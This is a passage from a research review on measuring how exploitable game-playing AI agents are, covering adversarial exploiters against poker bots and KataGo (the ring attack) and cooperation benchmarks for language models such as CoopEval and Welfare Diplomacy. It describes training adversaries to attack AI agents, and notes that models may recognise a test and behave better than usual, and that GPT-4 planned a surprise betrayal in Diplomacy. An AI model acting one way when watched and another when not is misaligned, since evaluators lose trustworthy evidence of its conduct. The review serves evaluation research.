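*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduces local best response, a test opponent for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that needs little computation. At the start of each hand, it treats every pair of private cards the program being tested could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it looks up how often the program takes that action with each pair and updates the probabilities. For example, if two pairs are equally likely and the program bets 80% of the time with the first and 20% with the second, a bet makes the first four times as likely as the second.

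Local best response then picks its own action on the assumption that nobody will bet again after the program's reply. Suppose the pot is *P* and there is no earlier bet to match. If the program folds to a bet of *a* with probability *f*, and local best response otherwise wins with probability *w*, the bet is worth

*fP* + (1 − *f*)[*w*(*P* + *a*) − (1 − *w*)*a*]

The assumption is often wrong, so the choices may be poor. But they are always legal poker moves, so the average winnings from them are a lower bound on exploitability.

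The table gives winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Slumbot placed second and Act1 third in a 2016 competition for poker programs. The "full-card" program treats every possible hand separately instead of grouping similar ones, but it plans for only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything.

| Actions open to local best response | Against Slumbot | Against Act1 | Against the full-card program |
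|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| The four actions, last two betting rounds only | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all four rounds | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

In the competition, any two of the top three programs differed by fewer than 24 of these units per hand. Folding every hand loses 750, less than a quarter of what Slumbot and Act1 each lose to the best version of the test. Slumbot beat Act1 head-to-head but lost more to local best response. These losses are only lower bounds on exploitability, so they don't show which program is more exploitable.

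The results depend heavily on the settings. With the same 56 bet sizes, local best response wins 763 from Slumbot if it may bet in every round and 3,763 if it can't bet until the third. As with attacks on classifiers, doing worse with more options is a sign of a weak test. Local best response does worse here because it chooses its bets greedily, betting large amounts early, when it has little information about Slumbot's cards.

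Local best response lost 536 to the full-card program when limited to the four actions, although an exact best response using the same actions won 90. Even the exact calculation understated how much the program could lose, because local best response won 2,403 when given a wider choice of bets. A program can be almost unexploitable in a simplified game and still lose heavily to moves the simplification left out.

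### Learned best responses

Once the agent is frozen, finding a best response becomes a single-player learning problem. Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter that searches ahead, using the agent's policy to predict how the agent will reply. A neural network learns from the exploiter's games to estimate the value of each position. This estimate replaces the assumption about future betting, so the method also works outside poker.

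In seven small games, the exploiter won between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact maximum possible against rough approximations of perfect play. In no-limit poker, it won 1,259 units per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. Local best response won less than that from the original Slumbot when it could bet in every round, but it won 4,020, more than three times as much, when it had to wait before betting. The exploiter's near-perfect results in small games therefore did not guarantee that it would be strong in a large one.

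Timbers and colleagues also tested two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns Go by playing itself. The weaker version won only 23% of its games against the stronger one. The exploiter won about 20% of its games against the weaker version and 40% against the stronger one, which they took as evidence that the weaker version was less exploitable. I find this unconvincing, because either version would win half its games against a copy of itself. The exploiter did worse than that against both, so it had not yet found a weakness in either.

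They then trained the exploiter in stages, first against AlphaZero with almost no search and finally with its usual 800 search steps per move. The exploiter's win rate rose to about 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as a win rate of 90% against an agent without search and 65% at 800 steps, but both are well above half. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have missed the weakness.

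### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their adversary could make only legal moves and had "gray-box" access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but not read the network's weights. KataGo did not learn from the games. The adversary began with a random network and practised against successively stronger versions of KataGo.

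Wang and colleagues trained a passing adversary against KataGo using 20.4 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After they blocked this mistake with a simple rule, the same adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

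Researchers trained a new adversary against the patched version of KataGo for 2,223 processor-days. This ring adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. The ring adversary also beats the unpatched version.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Ring adversary's win rate | Games |
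|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 steps per move.

### Why ratings and self-play missed the weakness

The ring adversary loses to most amateurs, yet it beats a program that defeats professionals. No rating can represent this. In the Elo system, which gives each player one number *R*, the chance that player A beats player B is

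1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

The adversary wins 97% of its games against KataGo, which implies a rating about 600 points higher than KataGo's, but it also loses to amateurs, which implies a far lower one. Ratings summarise results against the opponents a program has met, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses since KataGo's release in 2019.

The adversary's losses to amateurs also help show that it found a specific weakness in KataGo. A stronger all-round player would beat KataGo too, but its wins would not reveal such a weakness.

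Idealised self-play leads to unexploitable strategies, but practical training can settle on a strategy that works mainly against copies of the program itself. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) suggests that facing only an opponent that reasons the same way discourages exploration. The program may then learn to judge groups of stones in a way that fails badly when the stones form a ring.

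### Attempts to repair Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer added ring positions as starting points for a small share of its training games. The original ring adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after Wang and colleagues retrained it. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two defenses of their own. For the first, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they built a Go program with a vision transformer to see whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness.

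| Repaired program | Its search steps per move | Trained adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% | 5% |
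| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The adversary with the 91% win rate uses a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The others all use variations on the ring. The transformer has the same weakness, so the convolutional design is probably not the cause. Self-play training remains a likely one.

The repairs did make attacks harder. The adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed adversary took little computing, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

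Three of the adversaries in the nine-round series did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat. Those versions looked robust until the last adversary in the series beat them all. The training also appears to have weakened the program's ordinary play, as it lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo at equal search. Robust classifiers similarly lose some clean accuracy. In Go, the loss of strength is avoidable in principle, because perfect play would leave no weakness to exploit.

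### Varied opponents and search in other games

Both Go papers suggest training agents against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. The methods made the agents more robust, but a trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every agent. Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and timing low kicks.

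*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) tests whether search makes an agent harder to exploit in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game for AI competitions. The champion program, ByteRL, does not search. Rubin's searching agent won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two looked equally strong. But a trained opponent won 90.1% of games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the searching agent.

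These tests used different settings. In the direct match, the searching agent considered 64 possible versions of the opponent's hidden cards and did not know the opponent's deck. In the test that produced the 61.9% result, it considered 16 versions and knew the deck. Rubin also reused an attack that other researchers had developed for ByteRL, so an exploiter designed around the search might do better.

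### What a report on exploitability should state

Calculating a local best response requires the probability that the agent will take each action with every hand it might hold. Someone testing an online language model may see only its replies, but can approximate the probabilities by repeating queries. Without retraining, the ring adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. But a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the strategy from game records and used it to beat Leela Zero and to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. So if an adversary trained against one agent rarely beats another, that is weak evidence that the second agent is safe.

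A report should give the number of practice games, the compute and the method used to train an exploiter, including those used for any earlier exploiter it started from. Stating the compute as a percentage of the agent's own training compute can mislead. The transformer's adversary used 467% of its target's compute, mainly because the transformer had trained only briefly. That adversary's total of 2,632 processor-days was close to the ring adversary's 2,223. The training method can matter as much as the amount of compute. In a two-player form of the board game Diplomacy, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) raised an exploiter's win rate from 50% to 85.8% by improving how it learned.

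These tests kept the agent fixed while its opponent trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update during play, which might block an exploiter while it is still learning. If an agent normally remembers earlier games, testing a fixed version could overstate how exploitable it is, or understate it if a partner can teach the agent bad habits. Test reports should state whether the agent kept learning, when the evaluator reset it, and how much computation it used per move.

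In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues compared an agent that always folds with a rough approximation of perfect play. The two agents' exact exploitabilities were almost equal, at 1 and 1.01. The second agent was harder to exploit, but this showed in the exploiter's learning curves, which plot its earnings against its training budget, and would not show in a single final figure.

The curve should continue well beyond the point where it seems to flatten. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) trained exploiters for 50,000 games to check that its agents' good results were not due to undertrained exploiters. The agents remained hard to exploit in four of five video games. Even a flat curve may only mean that the exploiter is stuck, as the AlphaZero tests showed. An average over the end of the curve is a safer measure than the peak, which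 is partly luck. For the attack on ByteRL, Rubin reports an average of 90.1% and a peak of 97.0%.

### Why there is no counterpart to the pixel limit

The limit on pixel changes is meant to preserve a picture's true label. A game has no such label, and its rules don't separate partners that an agent should handle from those that no agent could. Requiring partners to play like ordinary ones wouldn't solve this, because two strategies that differ in one move can have very different effects, and the requirement would have excluded the ring adversary.

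In Go, a loss counts against the agent whoever the opponent is. But a sufficiently strong player would beat any imperfect agent, so some limit on the opponent's resources still makes sense. Tseng and colleagues propose three measures:

- *Human robustness:* the agent has no failures that a competent human, taking over at the right moments, would consistently avoid.
- *Training-compute robustness:* the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins a stated share of games, using no more computing per move than the agent.
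- *Inference-compute robustness:* how quickly the agent's results against an adversary improve as it gets more computing per move.

Training-compute robustness is the closest equivalent to a limit on pixel changes, because an evaluator can fix a compute budget and measure what exploiters gain within it. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the compute needed, since another attack may need less. The required win rate should be above 50%, because an attacker with a copy of the agent can win half its games without any training. The exploiter's gain avoids this problem by subtracting what a copy would earn.

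An attack budget does not ensure a useful test when an adversarial partner can ruin the game for both players. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested agents in a grid game where players collect coins. An ordinary adversary learned to collect none, so every agent scored zero and the test could not compare them. The paper also used adversaries that had to be rational, meaning that they had to play a best response to some possible partner. One of these revealed that an agent always played as if the two players would move around each other clockwise.

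Requiring partners to be rational can therefore serve some of the same purpose as the pixel limit. A simpler option is to require exploiters to maximise their own payoff. Both rules can exclude partners that would do damage at their own expense, so a report that covers such partners needs another limit, perhaps on how much payoff they may give up. In the ten-round game, a limit of 10 points would rule out always defecting against tit-for-tat, because the partner gives up 16 points by doing so.

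### What zero-sum games cannot show

In Go, the adversary's win is always the agent's loss, so one win rate describes both. In other games, an exploiter can gain without harming the agent. Suppose two copies of an agent meet in a narrow corridor, each waits for the other to step aside, and both earn 0. Replacing one copy with a partner that steps aside lets both players pass and earn 3 each. Reporting only the partner's gain would make this better coordination look like exploitation, so evaluations should report both players' payoffs.

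The best response to a cooperative agent may also be to cooperate, as with tit-for-tat when the end of the game is uncertain enough. An exploiter that learns to cooperate and gains nothing may have found the best response, or it may have missed a later betrayal that would have scored higher. In Go, by contrast, an adversary that only matches an imperfect agent has clearly not found a best response.

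Nor can zero-sum games show how protection against exploiters can make cooperation harder, as it does in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

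## Cooperation benchmarks with fixed partners

Training an opponent against a game-playing program shows how exploitable the program is, but researchers have mostly done this in games that leave no room for cooperation. Cooperation benchmarks measure how well agents work with a range of partners, but researchers nearly always choose those partners before seeing the agent under test.

### Axelrod's tournaments

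Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, invited game theorists to submit programs to a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. It had 14 entries plus a program that moved at random, and matches lasted 200 rounds. Every program played all the others and a copy of itself, and Axelrod ranked them by average score. Tit-for-tat won. He published the results and invited new entries for a second tournament, which drew 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again.

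Tit-for-tat never finishes a match ahead of its partner, because it defects only after its partner has. It won on total points, which depend on who else enters. The scores of the four agents from the ten-round game show how much the other entrants matter. The first column of scores is for a tournament with one of each agent, and the second adds another agent that always cooperates.

| Agent | Average score, four entries | Average score, five entries |
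|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 22.5 | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 22.0 | 27.6 |
| Tit-for-tat | 24.75 | 25.8 |
| First-round tester | 24.75 | 25.8 |

Adding one entry moves the agent that always defects from last place to first, although the existing agents haven't changed. Rank also depended on the other entrants in Axelrod's tournaments. He calculated that tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. When someone entered it in the second, other programs exploited its leniency and it finished 24th.

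A program's average tournament score combines points earned by cooperating with points earned by exploiting others, so it measures neither cooperativeness nor exploitability. Axelrod's second tournament was slightly closer to an adaptive test, since entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first and could design programs with it in mind. But they were trying to score well against the whole field, and a program designed only to exploit tit-for-tat would have had little chance of winning.

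### Held-out partners in Melting Pot and Concordia

Axelrod's entrants could study earlier programs before writing their own. Melting Pot, a benchmark DeepMind released in 2021 for agents trained by trial and error, instead tests agents with partners they have never met. Developers can train an agent on the rules of a game, called the substrate, and the evaluator then places the finished agent among other players, called the background population.

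*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference that applied the same idea to language models. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. Each team wrote software around the same small language model, Gemma 2, so the ranking compared the teams' designs and not their choice of model. The agents haggled over fruit prices, chose pubs with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played small games on a reality show.

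Each agent played as both a "resident" and a "visitor". In resident scenarios, copies of the agent made up most of the group, which tested whether their cooperation survived a few outsiders. In visitor scenarios, they were in the minority and had to work out how the others cooperated. The organisers changed the time, place and number of players between the development and test scenarios, and kept the test partners secret.

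The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest possible result in each scenario to the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 points lower in scenarios that the organisers had labelled in advance as requiring skills such as persuasion or negotiation. Smith and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the contest measures cooperation. Those scenarios may also be harder for a small language model in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that the model sometimes produced irrelevant text.

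Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the development scenarios than in the final test. They may have fitted their agents to the scenarios they could see, much as some leaderboard entries withstand AutoAttack but few other attacks. Without held-out partners and scenarios, the higher scores would have been the final results.

Holding out the test partners keeps the developer from fitting the agent to them. An adaptive exploiter is a partner that someone has fitted to the agent. A good test of exploitability should use an exploiter that the developer does not know, built by someone who knows the agent. Keeping the partners secret would not by itself reveal the first-round tester's weakness unless one of them happened to cooperate in round one and defect later.

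The contest included some uncooperative test populations to check whether agents could adapt when there was no opportunity to cooperate. The main ranking combines these results with the others in a single Elo rating. Reporting them separately would have given readers some evidence about exploitability without further testing.

### Twenty-five language models in 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, totaling 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and most last ten rounds. The prompt gives the number of rounds. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones, played against each other, copies of themselves, and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defect. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6,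 played against only the fixed strategies, once per pairing.

The models behaved similarly in coordination and competition games but very differently in cooperation games, where the share of cooperative moves ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table also shows how often selected models cooperated after their partner cooperated or defected in the previous round.

| Model | All rounds | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
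|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The rate over all rounds is a poor measure of cooperativeness. It falls when a model retaliates against a partner that defects, and an agent that cooperated unconditionally would score 100%. It also depends on the partners. Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72% of the rounds that preceded one of its moves, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku cooperated 39.8% of the time. If it had responded to cooperation and defection as it did but met partners as cooperative as Opus's, its rate would have been about 52%. That would remove 13 of the 32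 percentage points between the two models' rates, although some of Haiku's partners were less cooperative because Haiku had defected on them.

The cooperation rate after a partner's cooperative move is closer to cooperativeness as defined here, because it covers only cases where the partner has just shown some willingness to cooperate. GPT-5 Nano cooperates only 2.1% of the time in these cases, so hostile partners do not explain its low score.

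Cooperation rates also changed between model versions. They fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. That factor is wrong. GPT-5 Mini cooperates 6.3% of the time, so defections would nearly double, from about 50% of moves to 94%. The warning is still sound, and it means a cooperation score applies only to the exact version tested.

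### Does last-round cooperation protect an agent?

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in round nine but never in round ten, when Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of its games. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but concedes that they may just not reason backward from the last round. The paper concludes that only cooperation treated as a goal in itself is "robust to endgame exploitation".

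Measuring the exploiter's gain leads to a different conclusion. Suppose an agent cooperates in the last round with probability *q*. With the usual payoffs, a partner that defects in that round earns 1 + 4*q* on average, while a copy of the agent earns 1 + 3*q* − *q*². The exploiter's gain is the difference, *q* + *q*², which rises from 0 if the agent never cooperates in the last round to 2 if it always does.

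At 57%, the gain would be about 0.9 points, but that percentage includes games in which the partner had already defected. Affonso reports that in the standard prisoner's dilemma, the leading Claude models cooperated 100% of the time with a partner that always cooperates. An exploiter could act like that partner for nine rounds and then defect. If the model responded as it did in the test, the exploiter would gain 2 points and the model would lose 3, the same as with tit-for-tat.

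Gemini 3 Pro defects in round ten, but if it otherwise plays like tit-for-tat, an exploiter still gains 2 points by defecting in round nine.

Last-round cooperation protects the partner. Someone who cooperates with Gemini 3 Pro to the end gets 0 in round ten instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. This is useful to know, but it measures how much an agent exploits others, so it belongs in a third column. An agent that always cooperates does well on this measure and is still easy to exploit.

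### One-shot games and ways to sustain cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. In games played only once, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The older GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated.

They used four games. In the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game, a player always earns more by not contributing. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each do best by slightly undercutting the other, which drives both to the lowest price. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Six models played in every combination, three times each. In some conditions, the games came with one of these additions:

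- *Repetition:* the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- *Reputation:* players change partners each round and see the new partner's recent record. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- *Mediation:* players may let a mediator move for them. It might cooperate for everyone if all delegate, and defect for those who delegate if anyone doesn't.
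- *Contracts:* players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, such as compensation for cooperating.

The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Addition to the game | Average payoff, equal mix of models | Average payoff after simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
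| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Both papers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, though perhaps with different reasoning settings. In Affonso's repeated games, the models cooperated 69% and 57% of the time, respectively. Repetition explains most of the contrast with *CoopEval*'s one-shot games, because the same models also cooperated in *CoopEval* once the game was repeated. In its prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives each player 1 point and mutual cooperation gives 2, the average payoff rose from 1.10 to 1.77 with repetition. The models had the same instruction to maximise their own points in both conditions, so that instruction alone can't explain the one-shot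 defections.

The last round of a ten-round game resembles a one-shot game. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 almost never cooperated in that round, which fits *CoopEval*'s results. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32% of its last rounds, although it consistently defected in *CoopEval*'s one-shot games. It may have been returning its partner's earlier cooperation, or responding to a prompt that did not tell it to maximise its points. The papers don't separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by running the last round with and without an instruction to maximise points, and with and without a history of earlier rounds.

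Average payoffs can hide exploitation. With contracts in the public goods game, the six models averaged 1.44, close to the 1.5 that each would get from full cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" when contracts are available. Claude's average is very uncertain (±0.62), but a benchmark that published only the group's average would not show Claude's low payoff at all.

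### Tournaments with selection

*CoopEval* simulates selection by starting with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increasing the share of those that earn more. In one-shot games this removes the cooperators, but in repeated games it removes the models that cooperate badly, and the average payoff rises to 0.99. Tewolde and colleagues see this as a sign that the additions are robust against strong models. The evidence covers people switching among these six models, but not someone building an agent to exploit the others, which they leave to future work.

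In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments closer to Axelrod's, with selection between phases. Most began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each phase, they multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average. A strategy that scored 20% above average grew by 44%, while one with two copies died out if it scored less than half the average.

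The language models nearly always survived. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative partners and punished defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this put them at a heavy disadvantage. In one tournament, Gemini overwhelmed OpenAI's model and all but one of its other rivals. The main settings had only one tournament each, so chance may partly explain which strategies survived.

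The researchers also varied the chance that a match would end after each round, from 10% to 75%. With these payoffs, even the threat of permanent punishment can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. When the ending probability is 75%, that chance is only 25%. A model that keeps cooperating under those conditions is easy to exploit, while one that stops cooperating may be just as cooperative when cooperation can last. Reporting results separately for each ending probability helps distinguish these two kinds of model.

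Selection changes how often an agent meets each partner, but it doesn't create partners designed to exploit that agent. One classic strategy does adapt during a match, by estimating which of four simple rules its opponent is following and playing the best response to the most likely one. If it ever defected against the first-round tester after round one, the tester would keep cooperating. The strategy would then estimate that its opponent was an unconditional cooperator and defect from then on.

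### What fixed partners can establish

The table shows which of the two columns on a cooperation leaderboard each benchmark could fill.

| Benchmark | Partners | Does anyone fit a partner to the agent? | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's tournaments | Other entries and a random program | Partly, in the second tournament | Neither, because the average score mixes both |
| Melting Pot | Held-out players | No | Cooperativeness |
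| Smith and colleagues | Held-out players and other finalists | No | Cooperativeness, mixed with some results against uncooperative players |
| Affonso | Fixed strategies, and other models for 16 of the 25 | No | Cooperativeness, using the rate after a cooperative move |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Six language models | No | Cooperativeness of the group; individual payoffs mix both |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Classic strategies and language models | Only by one strategy, during a match | Neither, because survival depends on both |

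None of these benchmarks reports exploitability, but fixed partners can provide a lower bound on it if the evaluator knows what a copy of the agent scores against it. The nine frontier models in Affonso's study never played copies of themselves, so their results against the fixed strategies can't provide this bound. For the other 16 models, the published data include both kinds of match, so anyone could calculate it.

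The quality of the bound depends on luck. Anti-mirror, one of the strategies in Affonso's set, does the opposite of its opponent's last move. Suppose it plays the first-round tester for ten rounds. If it opens with cooperation, the tester keeps cooperating, so anti-mirror defects in every later round and earns the maximum of 48 points. If it opens with defection, the tester defects from round two onward, anti-mirror responds by cooperating, and it earns only 6. The test therefore reveals either the whole weakness or none of it, depending on an opening move that nobody would have chosen with the tester in mind.

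A partner that alternates between cooperation and defection, like one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's strategies, earns 40 against the tester. That reveals 10 of the 18 points an exploiter can gain. A varied set of fixed partners is therefore worth running before training an exploiter, provided the evaluator reports each partner's result.

Fixed partners are better suited to measuring cooperativeness and give every agent the same test. Choosing them is still difficult, because an agent may cooperate well with tit-for-tat but badly with partners that use a different convention.

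### Agents that recognise the test

A language model's training data probably includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and Axelrod's results. The model may recognise the game and repeat advice from that data, which would be weak evidence of how it behaves in an unfamiliar situation. Tewolde and colleagues leave out the games' names and label the actions "A0" and "A1", and Affonso uses randomly chosen letters. These precautions remove the most obvious clues, but a model could still recognise the game from its payoffs.

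Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers of limited use. This is only partly convincing, because researchers have written extensively about games with random endings. The models' written explanations also show that they often worked out which classic strategy they were facing. That is good play, but it suggests they were drawing on knowledge of these experiments.

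A model may also detect a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers have had little reason to worry about this with image classifiers, so the rules for testing classifiers don't directly help here. An agent that cooperates only when a situation looks like a test has the same kind of flaw as the first-round tester, because the behaviour of both depends on a cue that a partner can change.

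An evaluator can check for both kinds of recognition by presenting the same payoffs in several settings, such as a trade between two shops or the use of a shared warehouse. If cooperation varies widely across settings, the evaluator should not use the score from the plain version to represent the others. Affonso planned versions with cover stories but did not run them at scale. To measure exploitability, the evaluator can use a threat model in which the exploiter chooses the setting, as long as the evaluator scores that choice on fresh games.

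### Are simple games worth running?

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which sponsored the Concordia contest, has published a post doubting the value of more experiments with the prisoner's dilemma. Recent results give that view some support. In *CoopEval*, repetition recovered 77% of the possible benefit of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and 89% in the trust game, but only 36% in the traveler's dilemma and 33% in the public goods game. Someone who tested only the prisoner's dilemma would have greatly overestimated how well repetition works. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models do best there because the game is simple or common in their training data.

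Affonso likewise found that models that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma do not demand less when bargaining. A high cooperation rate in one simple game is therefore weak evidence of how a model will negotiate, because negotiating parties also have to agree on how to divide the benefits.

The objection is much weaker when the purpose is to calibrate an exploiter, which requires a game where the largest possible gain is known. The Concordia scenarios don't meet this requirement, because nobody knows the best response to a language model that is, for example, negotiating the price of fruit. The prisoner's dilemma does meet it, but these benchmarks have used the game almost entirely to rank agents, and rarely to test whether their partners could expose a weakness of known size.

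## Experiments that measure cooperation and exploitation in the same agents

Few researchers have measured how well an agent cooperates and then built a partner to exploit it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, asks applicants to take exploitability into account. It argues that cooperativeness differs from pure altruism, and that people are unlikely to deploy an agent that cooperates whatever its partner does. However, they can only avoid deploying such an agent if someone has tested for this weakness. The call cites the 2023 study *Welfare Diplomacy* as an example of such a test.

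### Welfare Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power in the early twentieth century. They negotiate in private, move armies and fleets, and compete for 34 supply centres. The first player to hold 18 centres wins. *Welfare Diplomacy* changes three rules:

- Each winter, players earn points equal to their supply centres minus their military units.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years.
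- Players try to maximise their own points, and nobody wins.

A player with five centres and three units earns 2 points that winter, or 5 if it disbands all its units. Everyone can therefore gain by disarming together, but a player without units can't defend its centres.

The paper proves that cooperation can be stable in a simplified version of the game with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral centre, everyone disarms in an agreed year, and the others seize the centres of anyone who cheats. In a ten-year game, this plan is a Nash equilibrium for any disarmament year except the eighth, which leaves too little time to punish cheating. Disarming earlier gives everyone more points. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a partner can always gain at least 2 points from a deterministic agent that ever cooperates with its copy. A known last round therefore doesn't make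 cooperative agents exploitable in every game.

Six language models of the time each played all seven seats in ten-year games, with five games per model. The paper measures cooperation by Nash welfare, the product of the players' average points per year, and reports its seventh root, which is the players' geometric mean. If one player earns nothing, the result is zero, however much the others earn. Under the rules, the best possible result is (5⁶ × 4)^(1/7), or about 4.84 points a year, reached when six players hold five centres each, one holds four, and nobody has any units from the first winter on.

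According to the paper's introduction, most of the agents reached high welfare by disarming but were highly exploitable. In the detailed results, however, many agents achieved no higher welfare than players who moved at random, and the paper names only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 as beating that baseline. Most of the models gave valid orders at a high rate, so inability to follow the rules does not explain the low scores.

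The exploiters played in three stages. They began as ordinary GPT-4 agents and behaved peacefully. Once the other players had ten or fewer units in total, or after three years, the exploiters switched to a policy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning for standard Diplomacy. That policy captured centres from players who had disarmed. When an exploiter had more than ten centres, or two years remained, the exploiters switched back to GPT-4, disbanded their units and collected points.

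A single exploiter was able to profit. In one game, Germany took a home centre from England, which had no units left. The GPT-4 agent playing England still described Germany as upholding its non-aggression pacts. Later in the game, the agent playing Austria wrote that Germany's aggression worried it, then disbanded its only unit. These agents didn't try to punish the attacker together, which the simplified game's equilibrium depends on.

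GPT-4 was less peaceful under the standard rules. When it played England, it planned to go along with Germany while preparing a surprise move against it. A cooperation score therefore depends on the model's instructions and the rules of the game as well as the model itself.

### What the exploitability score includes

*Welfare Diplomacy* compares what players earn as exploiters with what they earn in the same seats when the agent under test plays every seat. The researchers chose five single exploiters and five pairs. For each pair, they took the gain of the less successful member. They then reported the highest result among the single exploiters and the highest among the pairs:

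*E* = max over *C* of [min over *i* in *C* of (*u*ᵢ(exploiters in *C*, agent in all other seats) − *u*ᵢ(agent in all seats))]

*C* is a group of one or two exploiters, *i* is one of its members, and *u*ᵢ is that member's average points per year. For a single exploiter, this is the same as the exploiter's gain in the ten-round game, except that it covers only one exploiting strategy and a few seats.

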